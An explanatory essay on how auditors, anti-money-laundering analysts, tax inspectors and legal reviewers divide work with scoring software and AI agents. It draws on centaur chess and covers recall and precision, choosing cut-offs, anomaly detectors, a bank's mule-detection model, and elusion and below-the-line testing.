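# Dividing Work Between AI and Experts in Auditing, Compliance and Investigation

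## What a centaur arrangement is and where experts use one

In a centaur arrangement, a person and a machine share a task, and each does a defined part of it. Auditors, compliance officers and investigators have adopted this arrangement because they face far more transactions, documents and warnings than they can read. Usually, a program goes through everything and marks a small share of items as alerts, which can be payments, bookkeeping entries, documents or people. A trained person then examines the alerts and decides what to do about them. Triage means sorting alerts into those to close, those to examine and those to examine first. Some organisations now also let a language model gather the evidence on an alert and draft the conclusion.

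The term "centaur" comes from chess, where leading players began competing in partnership with computers in 1998. It refers to the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth.

### Centaurs in chess

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, described the idea that players could then use computers as partners to reach "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". The first match of this "Advanced Chess" took place in León, Spain, in June 1998, between Kasparov and the grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each had an hour per game and a computer running Fritz 5, a chess engine (a program that evaluates positions and proposes moves). They tied 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had won all four games of a fast match against Topalov without computers. Six games are weak evidence, but much larger samples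 also show that the better player's edge shrinks when both sides have an engine.

Freestyle tournaments, which a sponsor in Abu Dhabi funded from 2005, let players use any help, including teammates and several engines at once. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first tournament. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a strong colleague 2.5–1.5 in the final, although some grandmasters in the tournament were rated about 1,000 points above them.

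The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. They divided the resulting lines between them, and when one of them found something strong, they compared it across engines. They knew how each program tended to misjudge certain positions, and they sometimes overrode all of them. In the decisive game, almost every engine preferred a pawn move, but the pair played a queen move that they thought would force Dobrov's queen onto a worse square. In preparation, Stephen had tried that opening in hundreds of practice games.

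The best-known argument for centaurs comes from Kasparov, who wrote that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reproduces the passage.

The size of the centaurs' advantage in those years is less certain than the story suggests. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and 849 by computers playing alone. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched the engine's choice, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

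By 2014 centaurs had only a thin lead over unaided engines. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported on a 30-player event that Nickel directed, in which centaurs and unaided engines met 96 times in the first 18 rounds. The centaurs led 53.5 to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. They scored 20 of those wins with the white pieces, and Nickel took this as a sign that their advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening. One privately built engine on powerful hardware scored evenly against the centaurs over 30 games, so their whole lead came from games against the other engines. A centaur team won the event with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to the final table in The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

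Nickel also listed the benefits and drawbacks of having a human partner. People managed the clock, chose which lines to analyze more deeply and decided between moves that the engines rated equal. They also worked more slowly and made operating mistakes. In one game a player missed a winning queen check because several engines scored it as roughly a draw, and Nickel judged that the player had trusted them too much.

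Engines then overtook centaurs. In 2017 an engine won a comparable freestyle tournament, and the best centaur came third. In December of that year researchers announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself and surpassed a champion engine within 24 hours. Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) concluded that the human now added "absolutely nothing" to a chess team. This was an inference, since AlphaZero had played another engine and no centaurs, but later developments support it. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) recalled that the human's main job had been to choose between programs that disagreed. A newer system that combines up to ten programs makes that choice itself. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move, Jon Edwards won the world title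 with just two wins, one of which came from an opponent's clerical error. Edwards's *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) observed that strong events now regularly end without a single win.

### What the chess history suggests about professional work

In the management study *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) followed 112 players through ordinary, centaur and engine-only chess tournaments. In ordinary games, a rating about 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by roughly 22 percentage points. In centaur games, that effect almost vanished. Draws rose from 39% of ordinary games to 54% of centaur and 77% of engine games. People still differed in how well they did with engines, but this skill was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their ordinary chess strength. Employers applying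 these findings should therefore not assume that the most experienced investigator will also be the best at working with a machine.

Findings from chess apply only partly to auditing, compliance and investigation. Krakowski and colleagues point out that chess is a well-defined game with less uncertainty than most business decisions. A chess engine has complete information about the position, and every game ends in a result it can learn from. A bank's software has a record of the payments but not the reasons for them, and the people it is meant to catch adapt to avoid it. True outcomes are known only for the cases somebody chose to examine, a problem statisticians call selective labels. Unlike a chess move, an audit opinion or a tax demand also needs somebody who can answer for it.

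Forecasts based on chess differ. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, used chess as the precedent for a "centaur phase" in software engineering that might be "very brief", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* (2026). The essay *Cyborg periods*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that some fields may never reach the stage at which people add nothing, and gives the example of global supply chains, which people and machines have run together for decades.

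Coey (2026) dates the centaur age of chess from 2005 to about 2014 and offers a simple model of such periods. Output depends on tasks that AI can do and "bottleneck" tasks that it cannot, and whichever is scarcer limits output. If an investigator spends half the day collecting records and half weighing them, halving the time needed for weighing raises output by a third. Once AI has cut the collecting time to zero, the same improvement doubles output. The model explains why fast machine reading can make an expert's judgement more valuable for a time. However, it is not based on data, and Coey expects AI to take over the bottleneck tasks one by one.

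Testing is needed to show whether a given arrangement works. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* proposes "centaur evaluations", which score the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same task. They also record how much an extra minute of human time adds. The pair shows complementarity if it does better than either the person or the machine alone. Experiments have often found that the pair does worse than its better member.

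### Four professions and what each decides

A financial auditor checks the annual accounts that a company's management has prepared. Nobody can inspect every entry, so much of the work is choosing which balances to confirm with the bank, which invoices to trace to a delivery, and which odd bookkeeping entries to ask about. The auditor then signs an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to sway someone who relies on the accounts. The opinion covers the accounts as a whole and gives reasonable assurance, which is less than a guarantee.

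An anti-money-laundering analyst at a bank reviews alerts one at a time. Monitoring software raises an alert when, for example, a small shop starts to receive large transfers from abroad. The analyst compares the payments with what the bank knows about the customer, then either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it for fuller investigation. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the national authorities. The bank needs suspicion, not proof, to file a report, and it often never learns the outcome.

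Tax inspectors start from returns that taxpayers fill in themselves, and a tax authority has enough staff to audit only a small share of them. The inspector asks for records, compares them with the return and issues an assessment, a formal statement of the tax due, which the taxpayer can contest. The extra tax gives inspectors a fairly clear measure of success, but only for the returns they audit.

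A reviewer of legal documents usually works on a lawsuit or an official inquiry in which one side must hand over material relevant to the dispute. That can mean going through millions of emails. The reviewer, often a lawyer, marks each document as relevant or not and separates out privileged ones, such as confidential advice from the company's lawyers, which the company may withhold. The set of documents that goes to the other side is called a production. A court can impose penalties if a relevant document is left out, and handing over a privileged one can reveal the client's legal strategy.

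### Base rate, recall and precision

All four professions look for a few important items among many harmless ones, and the same measures apply to each. In an invented example, a program gives 1,000 cases a risk score and sends every case above a cut-off score to a person.

| | Truly problematic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (above the cut-off) | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| Set aside (below the cut-off) | 4 | 896 | 900 |
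| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all cases that are problematic, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall, the share of problematic cases that the filter catches, is 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly problematic, is 16 of 100, or 16%. The other 84 flagged cases are harmless and are called false positives. The term "false positive rate" is ambiguous, because statisticians divide the 84 by all 980 harmless cases and get about 9%, while people in banking often divide it by the 100 alerts and get 84%.

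Overall accuracy is of little use here. The filter sorts 912 of the 1,000 cases correctly, or 91%, but a program that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate without catching anyone.

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If a lower cut-off flagged 200 cases and caught 18 of the 20, recall would rise to 90% and precision would fall to 9%. The organisation would have to examine 100 more cases to find two more problems. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed case is, and a padded expense claim is far less serious than the financing of terrorism.

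The base rate also limits the precision of the alerts. If 200 of the 1,000 cases were problematic, a filter with the same recall and the same 9% error on harmless cases would have a precision of about 70%. An analyst who finds that most alerts are harmless may therefore be using a decent filter to look for a rare crime.

The analyst's errors reduce the share of cases caught further. If the analyst recognises 14 of the 16 problematic cases among the alerts, the arrangement catches 14 of 20, or 70%. Even a perfect analyst could not get above 80%, because the other four cases never reach the analyst.

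### Four ways to divide the work

Each of the arrangements below clearly divides the work between the person and the machine. Researchers who studied consultants reserved the word "centaur" for people who work this way, distinguishing them from "cyborgs", who work with the machine at every step, and "self-automators", who hand over the whole task.

Usually, software filters the cases and a person decides every case it flags. The bank's monitoring software and the tax authority's risk score both work this way. Nobody normally looks at the other cases, so being set aside in practice closes a case. The standard remedy is an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the set-aside cases to estimate what the filter missed.

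In a newer split, the machine investigates and the person approves. The machine is an investigation agent, a language-model system that uses tools to gather evidence on one case. It looks up the customer, searches the records and proposes a verdict with reasons, so the person starts from a finished draft. This split saves the most time per alert, but it exposes the reviewer to automation bias, the tendency to accept machine output without adequate checking or to miss what the machine did not flag.

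Under deferral, the machine decides the easy cases and sends the hard ones to a person. This requires two cut-offs instead of one. For example, a program might pay an expense claim that matches its receipt, reject an exact duplicate and send everything in between to an auditor. Experts then spend their time on the uncertain cases, but the machine's high-confidence errors take effect without anyone reviewing them.

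The person can also decide first and have the machine check the decisions. For example, a lawyer marks documents as relevant or not, and a program then lists pairs of nearly identical emails that the lawyer marked differently. This saves no reading time, but the expert forms a view before seeing the machine's output, so a disagreement between them is evidence that one has made a mistake.

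## How the machine scores cases and how the cut-off is chosen

A filter reads records and computes features (measurable properties, such as the hour of a posting) from them. It combines the features into a risk score, ranks the cases by score and puts those above the cut-off in a queue for a person.

Journal-entry testing in a financial audit shows how this works. A journal entry records a transaction in a company's books, with the accounts it affects, the amounts and usually a short description. A few false entries can inflate a year's profit, and the international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, requires auditors to test journal entries. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) point out in *Machine learning for journal entry testing* that one client's ledger for a year holds thousands to hundreds of thousands of postings.

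### Journal entries, from ledger to queue

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published an illustration of such a filter on 26 June 2025. In the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), an invented audit firm has built the tool and uses it on an invented listed retailer. The FRC described the tool as hypothetical, so the illustration shows what the regulator considers a sensible design but gives no evidence of how well it works.

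The inputs are the fields of the general ledger: the date and time of each entry, who posted it, its description, its value and the accounts it refers to. The team first checks that the ledger is complete and accurate, because the software cannot score a missing entry. The software can then compute features from these fields, such as how far an amount is from the usual amount for that description.

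The tool then scores each entry in two ways. A set of fixed rules gives a pass or a fail, and an anomaly model measures how unusual the entry is compared with the rest of the ledger. The firm decides how much weight to give each result and what total score requires the team to follow up. Suppose a failed rule adds two points, the anomaly model adds up to five, and the cut-off is four. An entry posted at midnight that fails one rule and looks only slightly unusual might get three points and need no follow-up. If its amount were also very unusual, it might get six points and require follow-up.

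In the illustration, the firm sets the weights and the cut-off by using professional judgement and testing them on data. The firm also requires the tool to show which features made an entry look unusual, so the auditor knows what to check.

Auditors may need to look beyond the entries in the queue. In the FRC's example, the model flags some entries because their values are uncommon for entries with that description at that time. The team finds that the values are correct. This suggests that the unflagged entries with the same description may be the odd ones, so the team checks those too instead of simply closing the flagged entries. It discovers that somebody recorded the description wrongly, although the transactions are genuine.

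### Fixed rules

A fixed rule flags a case that meets a written condition, such as a payment above a certain amount or an entry posted at a weekend. Staff can easily explain a rule to a supervisor, and it works even when the forbidden practice is common. An anomaly model finds only what is rare, so if a company's staff regularly post sales to the wrong account, the model won't flag those entries. The firm in the FRC illustration therefore keeps a rule that lists account combinations its technical experts consider improper.

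The weakness of rules is that they produce too many alerts. *AuditCopilot* (2025), which tests language models on ledger data, notes that standard journal tests tend to flag a huge number of transactions. Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, describes the same problem in banks. A rule with few conditions flags a lot of innocent activity, while a very detailed one produces few alerts and probably misses a lot. People who know the threshold can also keep their payments below it.

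Rules can also serve as inputs to a model. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (2026), a report on research in progress, derives features from the lists of entries that fail journal tests and adds them to the training data. A failed rule then raises or lowers the score along with the other features and no longer creates an alert by itself.

### Classifiers trained on past cases

A classifier learns from past cases that people have labelled as problematic or harmless. A common type, gradient-boosted trees, builds many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. These trees can detect combinations of features that no single rule covers, such as a new account with many senders and almost no balance at the end of each day.

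*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) compares a classifier of this type with simple rules. The researchers used 9.5 million synthetic transactions, of which about 0.1% were laundering. The features included the number and total value of an account's payments over the past hour, day and week, the variety of its counterparties, and whether money was mostly coming in or going out. The researchers computed each feature only from earlier transactions, trained the model on the oldest part of the data and tested it on the most recent 1.43 million transactions. These steps prevent the model from using information that a real system would not yet have.

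The rules flagged every transaction above a high amount and every transaction between banks in different countries. The table compares these rules with the classifier at three cut-offs. The counts for the top 1% and top 5% follow from the recall Nahimana and Gaba reported.

| Method and cut-off | Alerts | Laundering caught (of about 1,697) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 152,464 | 525 | 31% | 0.3% |
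| Classifier, strict cut-off | 72 | 64 | 4% | 89% |
| Classifier, top 1% of scores | about 14,300 | about 236 | 14% | 1.7% |
| Classifier, top 5% of scores | about 71,300 | about 580 | 34% | 0.8% |

At the strict cut-off almost every alert is genuine, but the classifier misses 1,633 laundering transactions. Nahimana and Gaba emphasise that this setting cuts the investigators' workload by roughly three orders of magnitude, from 152,464 alerts to 72, but it also catches only about an eighth as much laundering as the rules. The last row is the fairer comparison, because there the classifier catches slightly more laundering than the rules with fewer than half the alerts. This is an improvement, but a much smaller one than the strict cut-off suggests.

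About 63% of the transactions missed at the strict cut-off were for amounts between 1,000 and 10,000 currency units, which blend in with ordinary trade. When Nahimana and Gaba removed the features describing an account's behaviour over time, a standard measure of ranking quality fell by a third. All these results come from simulated data, and Nahimana and Gaba warn against treating them as forecasts for a real provider.

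Outside simulations, classifiers face the problem of selective labels, where a type of fraud that nobody has looked for is missing from the positive examples. If engineers also add unexamined customers to the training set as negative examples, the model may learn that such cases are harmless.

### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector needs no labels, which suits auditing, where confirmed false entries are rare. Detectors differ in how they measure unusualness. A nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an entry lies from the entries most similar to it. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, compresses each entry into a few numbers and then rebuilds it from them. It rebuilds typical entries well, so a large error marks an unusual one.

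Gronewald and colleagues tested nine detectors on four real client ledgers with between 3,461 and 279,975 postings. They planted five kinds of anomaly in each ledger, including extreme amounts, unusual payment periods and postings to accounts never used before. On the largest ledger, three detectors each placed an average of 98 planted anomalies among their 100 top-ranked postings, but at least 95.8 of those 98 were postings to never-used accounts. An auditor working through one of those lists would have learned almost nothing about the other four kinds of anomaly.

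This is partly because of how the software represents an account. In "one-hot" encoding, each account gets its own column of zeros and ones. The learned patterns can't explain the column for a previously unused account, so the entry stands out strongly. Another method replaces the account with the number of times it occurs. With this method, the detectors largely failed to find postings in which the account on the other side of the entry was new. The same model can therefore produce different alerts for the same ledger, depending on a technical choice that the auditor may never hear about.

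Gronewald and colleagues proposed "fair-share type recall" to measure how alerts are spread across types of anomaly. It divides the review budget equally among the types and gives no credit for hits beyond a type's share. If a type has fewer anomalies than its share, the remainder goes to the other types. With 100 reviews and five types, each share is 20. A list with 96 anomalies of one type and two of another gets full credit for the first and a tenth for the second, so it scores (1 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.22. On the largest ledger, the three detectors with about 98 hits scored at most 0.226. A nearest-neighbour detector found a third as many anomalies but scored at least 0.284, because its hits covered several types.

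A detector that finds many kinds of anomaly on one ledger can still miss a kind on another. On a public synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries with eight kinds of anomaly, two simple detectors that examine each field separately found all eight kinds within their 1,386 top-ranked entries. The nearest-neighbour detector found the most anomalies in its top 1,000, but an auditor would have had to read 4,641 entries down its list to reach the first "cross-linked clearing", an anomaly in how entries relate to one another. Even a classifier trained on the correct labels found none of this kind in its top 1,000. Gronewald and colleagues infer that the problem comes from describing each entry separately, which leaves out the relations between entries.

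Retraining the model on the auditor's decisions did not solve this. When Gronewald and colleagues did so on the public ledger, hits per 100 reviews rose from 40.0 to 68.3, but the average number of anomaly types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. The labels came from the cases the model had ranked highest, so it mostly learned to find more of what it was already finding. Firms that judge a tool by its hit rate could easily mistake this improvement for better coverage. The researchers planted the anomalies themselves or took them from a generator, so the results show which patterns the detectors can find but are weaker evidence of how often those patterns are fraud.

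### Network features

Network features describe how a case is connected to others. They help detect smurfing, in which launderers split a large sum into many small transfers and route them through several accounts. Each transfer looks ordinary, but the pattern of one sender, many go-betweens and one recipient is unusual. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) computes a score from these patterns and feeds it to tree-based models. On synthetic data, about 70% of the resulting alerts were for genuine laundering accounts, except for a pattern called "existing mules". More than half of the alerts from two earlier network methods were false.

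The main limit is that a bank has records only of transfers to and from its own accounts, and Redhead explains that privacy law makes it very hard for banks to combine their data. The more banks a launderer uses, the less of the pattern each bank has in its records. Nahimana and Gaba describe the same obstacle in Rwanda, where linking accounts across mobile-money providers in enough detail is currently neither technically nor legally feasible.

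### A money-mule system in production

Most of these results come from planted or simulated cases. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report on a system that their employer, the Singaporean bank OCBC, ran in production for a month. The system looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive money from fraud and quickly pass it on.

The system scores customers with gradient-boosted trees and 280 features, most of which describe transactions over the past 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. Others cover the customer's age, number of accounts and links to people about whom the bank has already filed suspicious transaction reports. The labelled data came from police seizure orders and earlier investigations and covered about 2,100 customers. Mules made up 77% of the records, so the engineers added customers from the general population until there were five non-mules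 for each mule.

Each week the model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases, but analysts can investigate only about 100. The cut-off is a score of 0.8, which gave the best balance of precision and recall in testing. A person still makes every decision. For each alert, the software identifies the ten features that affected the score most, and a language model turns them into a short explanation for the analyst.

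Monthly alerts rose from 211 under the old rules to 302, and the share that analysts confirmed as mules rose from 61% to 89%. Multiplying these gives about 129 confirmed mules a month before and 269 after. This is the strongest evidence in this section that a classifier can beat fixed rules in real use, because the bank got more alerts and more accurate ones.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The comparison covers one month at one bank against an earlier system, so a change in the number of mules or in police activity could account for part of it. The counts are also hard to reconcile, because Zhang and colleagues state that analysts reviewed 100 of the model's cases in each of four weeks in December 2025, which makes 400, not 302. Before deciding, the analysts read an explanation of why a customer looked suspicious, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may influence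 judgement. In tests, the language models sometimes overstated a feature's contribution, occasionally by a factor of ten.

The reported recall of 82% needs careful interpretation because Zhang and colleagues calculated it only from cases that somebody had reviewed, and analysts reviewed at most about one in 200 of the cases scored. Nobody knows how many mules were among the rest. Estimating that number would require reviewing a sample of cases from below the cut-off.

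Customer age influenced the scores more than any other feature, and the model rated older customers as riskier. The bank left out gender and ethnicity, but the authors accept that age and geography can still lead to indirect discrimination and need monitoring.

### Choosing the cut-off

A ranking does not settle how far down the list people should read. One way to decide is to compare the cost of reviewing a case with what the review is likely to save. Let p be the probability that the case is truly problematic, c the cost of a review, L the loss avoided if the reviewer catches the problem, and r the reviewer's recall. On average a review saves p × r × L, so it is worth doing when

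p × r × L > c, or p > c / (L × r).

If a review costs $40, catching a problem avoids a loss of $4,000 and the reviewer recognises 90% of problems, the cut-off is a probability of 40 / (4,000 × 0.9), or about 1.1%. At that probability, 90 reviews cost $3,600 and include one problematic case on average. The reviewer has a 90% chance of catching it, so the average saving is also $3,600.

A case with a 98% chance of being harmless still deserves a review, because the review costs $40 and the avoidable loss is $4,000. If the avoidable loss were $400, the cut-off would rise to 11%. A less reliable reviewer also raises the cut-off. With a recall of 45%, it would be 2.2%, because each review would save half as much.

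The formula leaves out the harm of a wrong escalation, such as freezing an innocent customer's account. Suppose reviewers wrongly escalate 5% of harmless cases and each error costs $400. Reviewing a harmless case then costs $20 more on average, and the cut-off rises from 1.1% to about 1.7%.

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, use the same kind of reasoning to set a cut-off directly on the score. They assume that the scores of harmless events and of attacks each follow a bell curve of the same width. The best cut-off is then

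(m₀ + m₁) / 2 + s² / (m₁ − m₀) × ln(η),

where m₀ and m₁ are the average scores of harmless events and attacks, s is the standard deviation, and η is the cost of a false alarm times the share of harmless events, divided by the cost of a missed attack times the share of attacks. Take averages of 0 and 2, a standard deviation of 1 and attacks that make up 2% of events. If missing an attack is 49 times as costly as a false alarm, η is 1 and the cut-off lies halfway between the averages, at 1. If it is only ten times as costly, the cut-off moves up to about 1.8, and the system flags fewer events.

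Three practical problems arise when an organisation tries to apply such formulas.

The score has to be a true probability. Many models produce scores that rank cases well but do not match real frequencies, especially after engineers have changed the mix of cases in the training data. Calibration corrects this by adjusting the scores so that about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 turn out to be problematic. Zhang and colleagues calibrated their model and found that scores above 0.8 closely matched real frequencies. Below that, each score range contained at most eight reviewed cases. A cost formula that puts the cut-off near 1% therefore relies on scores that the bank has almost no outcomes to check against.

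Losses also vary between cases. A 1% chance of catching a $1 million fraud is worth more than a 50% chance of catching a $500 one, so a queue ordered by probability alone wrongly puts the $500 case first. Multiplying each probability by the amount at stake corrects this. For money laundering, the amount is hard to estimate because most of the harm falls on people other than the bank.

There may be more cases above the cut-off than staff can review. Staff usually work down the ranking until time runs out, which in effect sets a higher cut-off. Aljumaily and colleagues formalise this by choosing the cut-off with the greatest net benefit among those that keep the number of alerts within the analysts' capacity. In banking, limiting alerts to staff capacity can be unlawful. Redhead reports that the US Treasury's financial crimes agency has fined banks for capping alerts at a number their existing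 investigators could handle, because the narrower settings let suspicious activity go unreported. An organisation that uses the formula can at least see how many worthwhile reviews it is skipping and weigh that against the cost of hiring.

### One million transactions

An example shows how the filter's errors combine with the reviewers' errors. Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 transactions, 1,000 of them suspicious. The filter flags 90% of the suspicious transactions (its recall) and 2% of the harmless ones. Of the transactions they receive, the reviewers escalate 90% of the suspicious ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

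| | Suspicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transactions | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the filter | 900 | 19,980 | 20,880 |
| Escalated by the reviewers | 810 | 999 | 1,809 |

Because the base rate is so low, only 4.3% of the alerts are suspicious. After review, 45% of the escalated transactions are.

Reviewing 20,880 alerts at $40 each costs about $835,000. If each suspicious transaction that reviewers catch avoids a $4,000 loss, the 810 they catch are worth $3.24 million. The 4.3% average over all alerts is compatible with the formula's 1.1%, which applies to the least suspicious alert worth reading.

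The arrangement misses 190 suspicious transactions. The reviewers wrongly close 90, and the filter never flags the other 100. A second reviewer could find the 90 in the file of closed alerts, but the other 100 are scattered among 979,120 transactions that nobody has looked at, about one in every 9,800.

Halving the filter's false positive rate to 1% would cut the alerts to 10,890 and nearly double their precision, but that alone would not catch any more suspicious transactions. The bank would gain only if it used the time this saved reviewers to lower the cut-off or examine each alert more thoroughly.

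### The "95% false positives" figure

In the example, about 96% of alerts are harmless, close to a figure that people in banking often repeat. Joshua Fruth, a director at an anti-money-laundering consultancy, wrote in *Anti-money laundering controls failing to detect terrorists, cartels, and sanctioned states* (Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence, 2018) that investigators close over 95% of alerts as false positives at the first review, and that about 98% never lead to a suspicious activity report. Fruth gave no source for either number.

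Redhead interviewed 63 experts and collected estimates published between 2010 and 2020 by the consultancies PwC, EY, Bain and McKinsey. The published estimates ranged from about 70% to 95%. The interviewees most often put the rate at 80% to 90%, and thought that 2% to 10% of alerts led to a report. In EY's figures, 14% of alerts in retail banking led to a report, compared with 0.2% in capital markets.

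No primary source for exactly 95% has turned up. The closest evidence is a survey of 19 US banks in the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts. If each report came from exactly one alert, about 96% of alerts led to no report. But investigators can combine several alerts into one report, and some reports start with a tip from staff. The survey also comes from a body that represents banks and wants the reporting rules changed.

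A report is also weak evidence that an alert was right. Among the surveyed banks that kept records, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. An alert that an analyst closed may have flagged real laundering, so the banks' false positive rate is the share of alerts that analysts closed, not the share that were wrong.

A high figure can also reflect a low base rate. In the example, one transaction in 1,000 is suspicious before filtering and one in 23 afterwards, so suspicious transactions are about 43 times as common among the alerts as among all transactions. Whether the filter is good depends on how many suspicious transactions it missed and whether a different method would have caught them with fewer alerts.

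### When reviewing more alerts lowers detection

Aljumaily and colleagues describe a case in which reviewing more alerts catches fewer problems. They simulated a cyber-defence system with three detectors, which watch a network, individual computers and industrial equipment. Attacks made up 2% of events. Before any review, the system detected 98.4% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 14.3% of harmless events. The simulated analysts had the same error rates as the reviewers in the banking example, with 90% recall and 5% false escalations.

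| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks detected | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

Reviewing every alert cut false alarms to about an eighteenth of their level at minimal review, but detection fell by almost nine percentage points. Both results follow from the assumption that the system acts on every alert nobody reviews, for example by blocking the connection, so an analyst can only cancel an action. Most cancellations are correct, but the analyst also cancels 10% of the responses to real attacks, and more review means more of these mistakes.

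In auditing and compliance, an unreviewed alert usually stays in the queue, and nothing happens to the customer or the entry. Under that assumption, the finding reverses. Reviewing a random 12% of the alerts would detect only about 11% of attacks (0.984 × 0.12 × 0.9), while reviewing all of them would again detect 88.5%. An organisation therefore needs to know what its software does with unreviewed alerts before it applies the finding.

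The model by Aljumaily and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. It picks alerts for review at random, so each additional review has the same average benefit and harm. If costs per case are also constant, the best choice is to review either everything or nothing, depending on how costly a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. Reviewing only some alerts makes sense when the system can identify the doubtful ones and send those to the analyst. Aljumaily and colleagues name random selection as a limitation and have not tested the model on real incidents.

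In the million-transaction example, if the bank automatically blocked every flagged transaction, it would stop 900 suspicious ones and 19,980 harmless ones. With full review, it would stop 810 suspicious ones and 999 harmless ones. The reviewers would let through 90 suspicious transactions and 18,981 harmless ones, or about 211 harmless transactions for each suspicious one.

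## Checking the cases the machine set aside

When a filter wrongly flags a customer, someone usually discovers the mistake. An analyst reads the file and closes it, or the customer complains about a frozen account. When a filter wrongly sets a case aside, nobody opens the file and the launderer has no reason to complain, so the engineers never receive a correction. The bank can calculate the filter's precision from the alerts it has reviewed, but not its recall, which also depends on how many cases the filter missed.

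Somebody has to read some of the cases the machine set aside to find out whether it missed any problems, because reviewing the flagged cases more carefully can't show this. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing two imaginary collections that have the same flagged cases. Every set-aside case is harmless in the first collection and a problem in the second. A person who reads only the flagged cases gets identical results from both, so they can't tell which one they have.

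### Elusion tests, below-the-line tests and random audits

Lawyers use an elusion test to check the documents the machine set aside. They review a random sample of those documents and use the share that is relevant to estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of relevant documents in the whole set-aside pile.

Lawyers differ on which documents belong in the pile. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* includes only documents that nobody intends to review or produce. In a patent dispute over a portable neck fan, which the law firm Sidley summarised, a court-appointed special master also included documents that reviewers had read and judged not responsive. The wider definition catches the reviewers' mistakes as well as the filter's. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall,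 and recommends sampling the reviewed documents too.

The sample also has to cover every stage of filtering. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a US case decided in mid-2026, LinkedIn first ran 25 search strings and then had a generative AI tool judge the documents that matched. A sample of the tool's rejects would not include documents that the search strings had already removed.

The plaintiffs in that case asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, and the court refused. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, explain that a party must point to a "specific deficiency" before it can examine how its opponent searched. This is hard because the best evidence of a deficiency is in documents that only the opponent has. But Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, describe how a court in the same district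 ordered Uber that month to hand over a random sample of training documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive.

Banks call their version of this check below-the-line testing. Analysts investigate some transactions that scored too low to raise an alert, usually ones just under the threshold, to find out whether the threshold is too high.

U.S. Bank ran such tests and ignored the results. The bank capped its alerts at the number its staff could handle, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2018). Its tests regularly showed that it should have filed suspicious activity reports on more than 25% of the tested transactions, and in some tests on as many as 80%. The responsible employees repeatedly asked for more staff and lower thresholds. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial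 crimes agency, said the bank ended the testing instead of removing the caps. The parent company accepted a $528 million penalty, and the bank owed FinCEN a further $70 million.

The bank later reanalysed the six months before it began to fix its monitoring, which produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 reports. That is about 9%, far below the 25% to 80% in the tests. A small below-the-line sample is good evidence on whether to move the threshold, but a bank shouldn't apply its rate to everything it set aside to estimate the total number of missed cases.

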